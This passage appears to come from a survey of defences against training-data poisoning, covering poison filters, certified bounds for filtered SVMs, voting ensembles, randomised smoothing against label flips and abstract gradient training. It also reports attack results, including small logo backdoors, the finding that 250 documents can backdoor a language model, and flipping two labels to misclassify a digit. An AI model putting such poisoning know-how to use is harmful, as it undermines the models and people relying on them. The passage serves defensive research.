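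| Spectral signatures (filter) | 0% | 92.1% | 9 min |
| Differentially private, most noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 min |
| Adversarial training, shifts up to 8 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 min |
| Adversarial training, shifts up to 16 | 5% | 59.0% | 43 min |
| Training on poison, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 min |
| Training on poison, three quarters | 10% | 88.6% | 40 min |

Training on poison reduces accuracy much less than adversarial training does, but takes about five times as long as training with no defence. The filters did better on every measure against this attack, because it places many poisoned images close together, where they are easy to find. Against gradient matching, when the whole network was trained from scratch, the filters gave much weaker protection than training on poison.

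Searching for the worst case was less successful against visible patches. Geiping and colleagues put a small logo on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the backdoor worked 79.7% of the time. Optimising the patches used in the defence took six hours and left the backdoor's success rate at 79.9%. Pasting pieces of other training images onto each image reduced it to 25.6%, with no measurable extra time and almost no loss of accuracy.

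### A certificate for filtering and a hinge loss

A defence that survives every attack tried against it may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a result by more than a given amount. Certificates were already common for adversarial examples, where the model is fixed, but poisoned data can change every parameter of the model.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a defender who discards every example outside a permitted region and trains a linear SVM on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and may add *a* poisoned examples for every clean one. In the first case, the permitted region is fixed in advance.

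Take any reference model. The trained model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total cannot exceed the reference model's. The poison can add at most a times the highest loss that the reference model has anywhere in the permitted region. The trained model's average loss on the clean data is therefore at most

(reference model's average clean loss) + a × (its highest loss in the region)

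For example, if the two losses are 0.02 and 0.2 and a is 0.3, the limit is 0.08. Without a filter, the highest loss would be infinite, so the limit depends on the filter as well as the loss function.

To find a good reference model, Steinhardt and colleagues alternate between finding the permitted point with the highest loss and adjusting the model to reduce that loss. The points they find also form an attack. For large data sets, the damage from this attack approaches the certified limit, so the limit cannot be much higher than the damage an attack can actually cause.

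Their filter removed examples too far from the centre of their class, either in straight-line distance or along the line between the two class centres. It used the true centres, which a real defender would not know. On 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, the certified error was at most 7%, even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. On 1,800 images of dogs and fish, it was at most 10%. No attack they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset.

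Film reviews were much harder to protect. Three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the rating, so an attacker has many ways to construct poisoned reviews that pass the filter.

When the centres were estimated from the poisoned data, the digits were still safe with up to five poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. With 30, the poison moved the estimated centres and rotated the permitted region, which let in points that the original filter would have rejected. The error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%.

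The certificate assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the training data, and that discarding some clean examples barely changes the model. It also requires a convex loss and access to clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess a defence during design rather than a guarantee for a deployed model. The certificate bounds the average loss, so it does not rule out targeted attacks or backdoors.

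### Voting and random labels

Voting gives a separate guarantee for each prediction. The defender divides the training data into parts that do not overlap, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. An added poisoned example can affect only the model trained on the part it enters.

Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for one class and 20 for the runner-up. Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from the first class to the second, which shrinks the lead by two. With 24 poisoned examples, the first class still wins by at least 46 to 44. This proof holds for any model and any poison, even clean-label poison that the models fit perfectly. It also applies to an input with a backdoor trigger, where it guarantees that the vote gives the same answer as it would have without the poison.

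The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes such guarantees as strong but often computationally demanding. The poisoning budget is also measured as a number of examples, which fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model of any size they tested. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 added documents would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 separately trained models.

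Randomised smoothing uses a similar vote against label flips. For adversarial examples, the method adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. For label flips, it randomly flips each training label with probability q before training, and takes the most common prediction over many such runs.

The guarantee holds because one false label changes the distribution of the noisy labels only slightly. With q = 40%, a positive label remains positive 60% of the time. If the attacker flips it first, it is positive 40% of the time. This difference is small enough that a single flip cannot change the majority prediction if more than two thirds of the runs agree on it. For five flips, about 80% of the runs must agree.

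More noise hides the attacker's flips better but also hides the correct labels. According to Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for linear and kernel models. (A kernel model is linear in features computed from the inputs.)

### How many flipped labels change one prediction

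Some certificates measure how vulnerable a data set is instead of changing the training procedure. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and misclassifies a chosen input. They prove that computing this number exactly is NP-hard, and compute lower and upper bounds on it.

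The lower limit comes from splitting the data into parts, solving the problem exactly on each part with an integer program, and adding up the answers. This is valid because any set of flips that works for the whole data set must also work within each part. The upper limit comes from adding many copies of the chosen input with the wrong label, training a classifier, and counting the original examples that it gets wrong.

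Across 15 data sets with 1,335 to 80,136 training examples, the average upper limit ranged from about 0.8% to 32% of the labels. Flipping just two of 1,404 training labels was enough to make a linear classifier label one handwritten 0 as a 4. The lower limits were much weaker, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the data sets. On census data, the lower limit averaged 87 flips and the upper limit 2,542.

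The lower limit is not guaranteed to hold for a model trained with an outlier-tolerant objective, because it covers only classifiers that fit every label after the attack. A model that leaves some labels unfitted might make the mistake the attacker wants after fewer flips. The upper limit does not guarantee that an attack will succeed, because the victim's training procedure may produce a different classifier. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels and trained new models, the models misclassified the chosen inputs between 17 and 100% of the time, depending on the data set.

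### Following every possible training run

Abstract gradient training keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter throughout training, without changing the procedure. The limits are wide enough to include every value that a permitted poisoning attack could produce. After each step of gradient descent, the method calculates new limits from the old ones and the possible gradients. If all the models within the final limits give an input the same label, no permitted attack can change that prediction.

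A small example shows how this works and where it becomes imprecise. Training fits a line through the origin to (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The slope starts at 0, and each step adds 0.01 times the sum, over the four points, of residual times input. The attacker may change one label by at most 1. The most harmful choice is the label of (4,4), which changes the sum by up to 4.

On clean data, the slope is 0.30 after one step and 0.51 after two. With poison, it must lie between 0.26 and 0.34 after the first step. To find the highest slope after the second step, the simplest version of the method adds the largest possible update to the highest current slope, 0.34. But that update occurs only when the current slope is 0.26, and a single training run can't have both slopes at the same step. The method therefore gives a range of 0.418 to 0.602, which is wider than the true range of 0.442 to 0.578.

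These errors accumulate, and after 20 steps the calculated range in this example is about 50 wide, although the true range is never wider than 0.27. The certificate is still valid but too loose to be useful. The 2025 framework can obtain tighter limits with mixed-integer programming, which takes more computation. The framework covers attackers who change examples slightly and attackers who replace a limited number of them completely.

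The exact method from 2026 avoids the accumulated errors by putting the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into one large optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and any upper limit it proves on the damage is a certificate. When an attack's damage equals the proven limit, the defender knows the worst possible damage exactly. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the training run, but it applies only to one set of starting parameters and one order of the examples.

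So far this is practical only for very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues tested models with a single linear layer on data sets of 80 to 320 training examples, and allowed up to one hour per problem. On a set of 100 points from two interlocking half-moons, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when fewer than six labels were flipped. With more flips, it still gave a valid limit on the damage. The older methods that track ranges could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% in any classification test.
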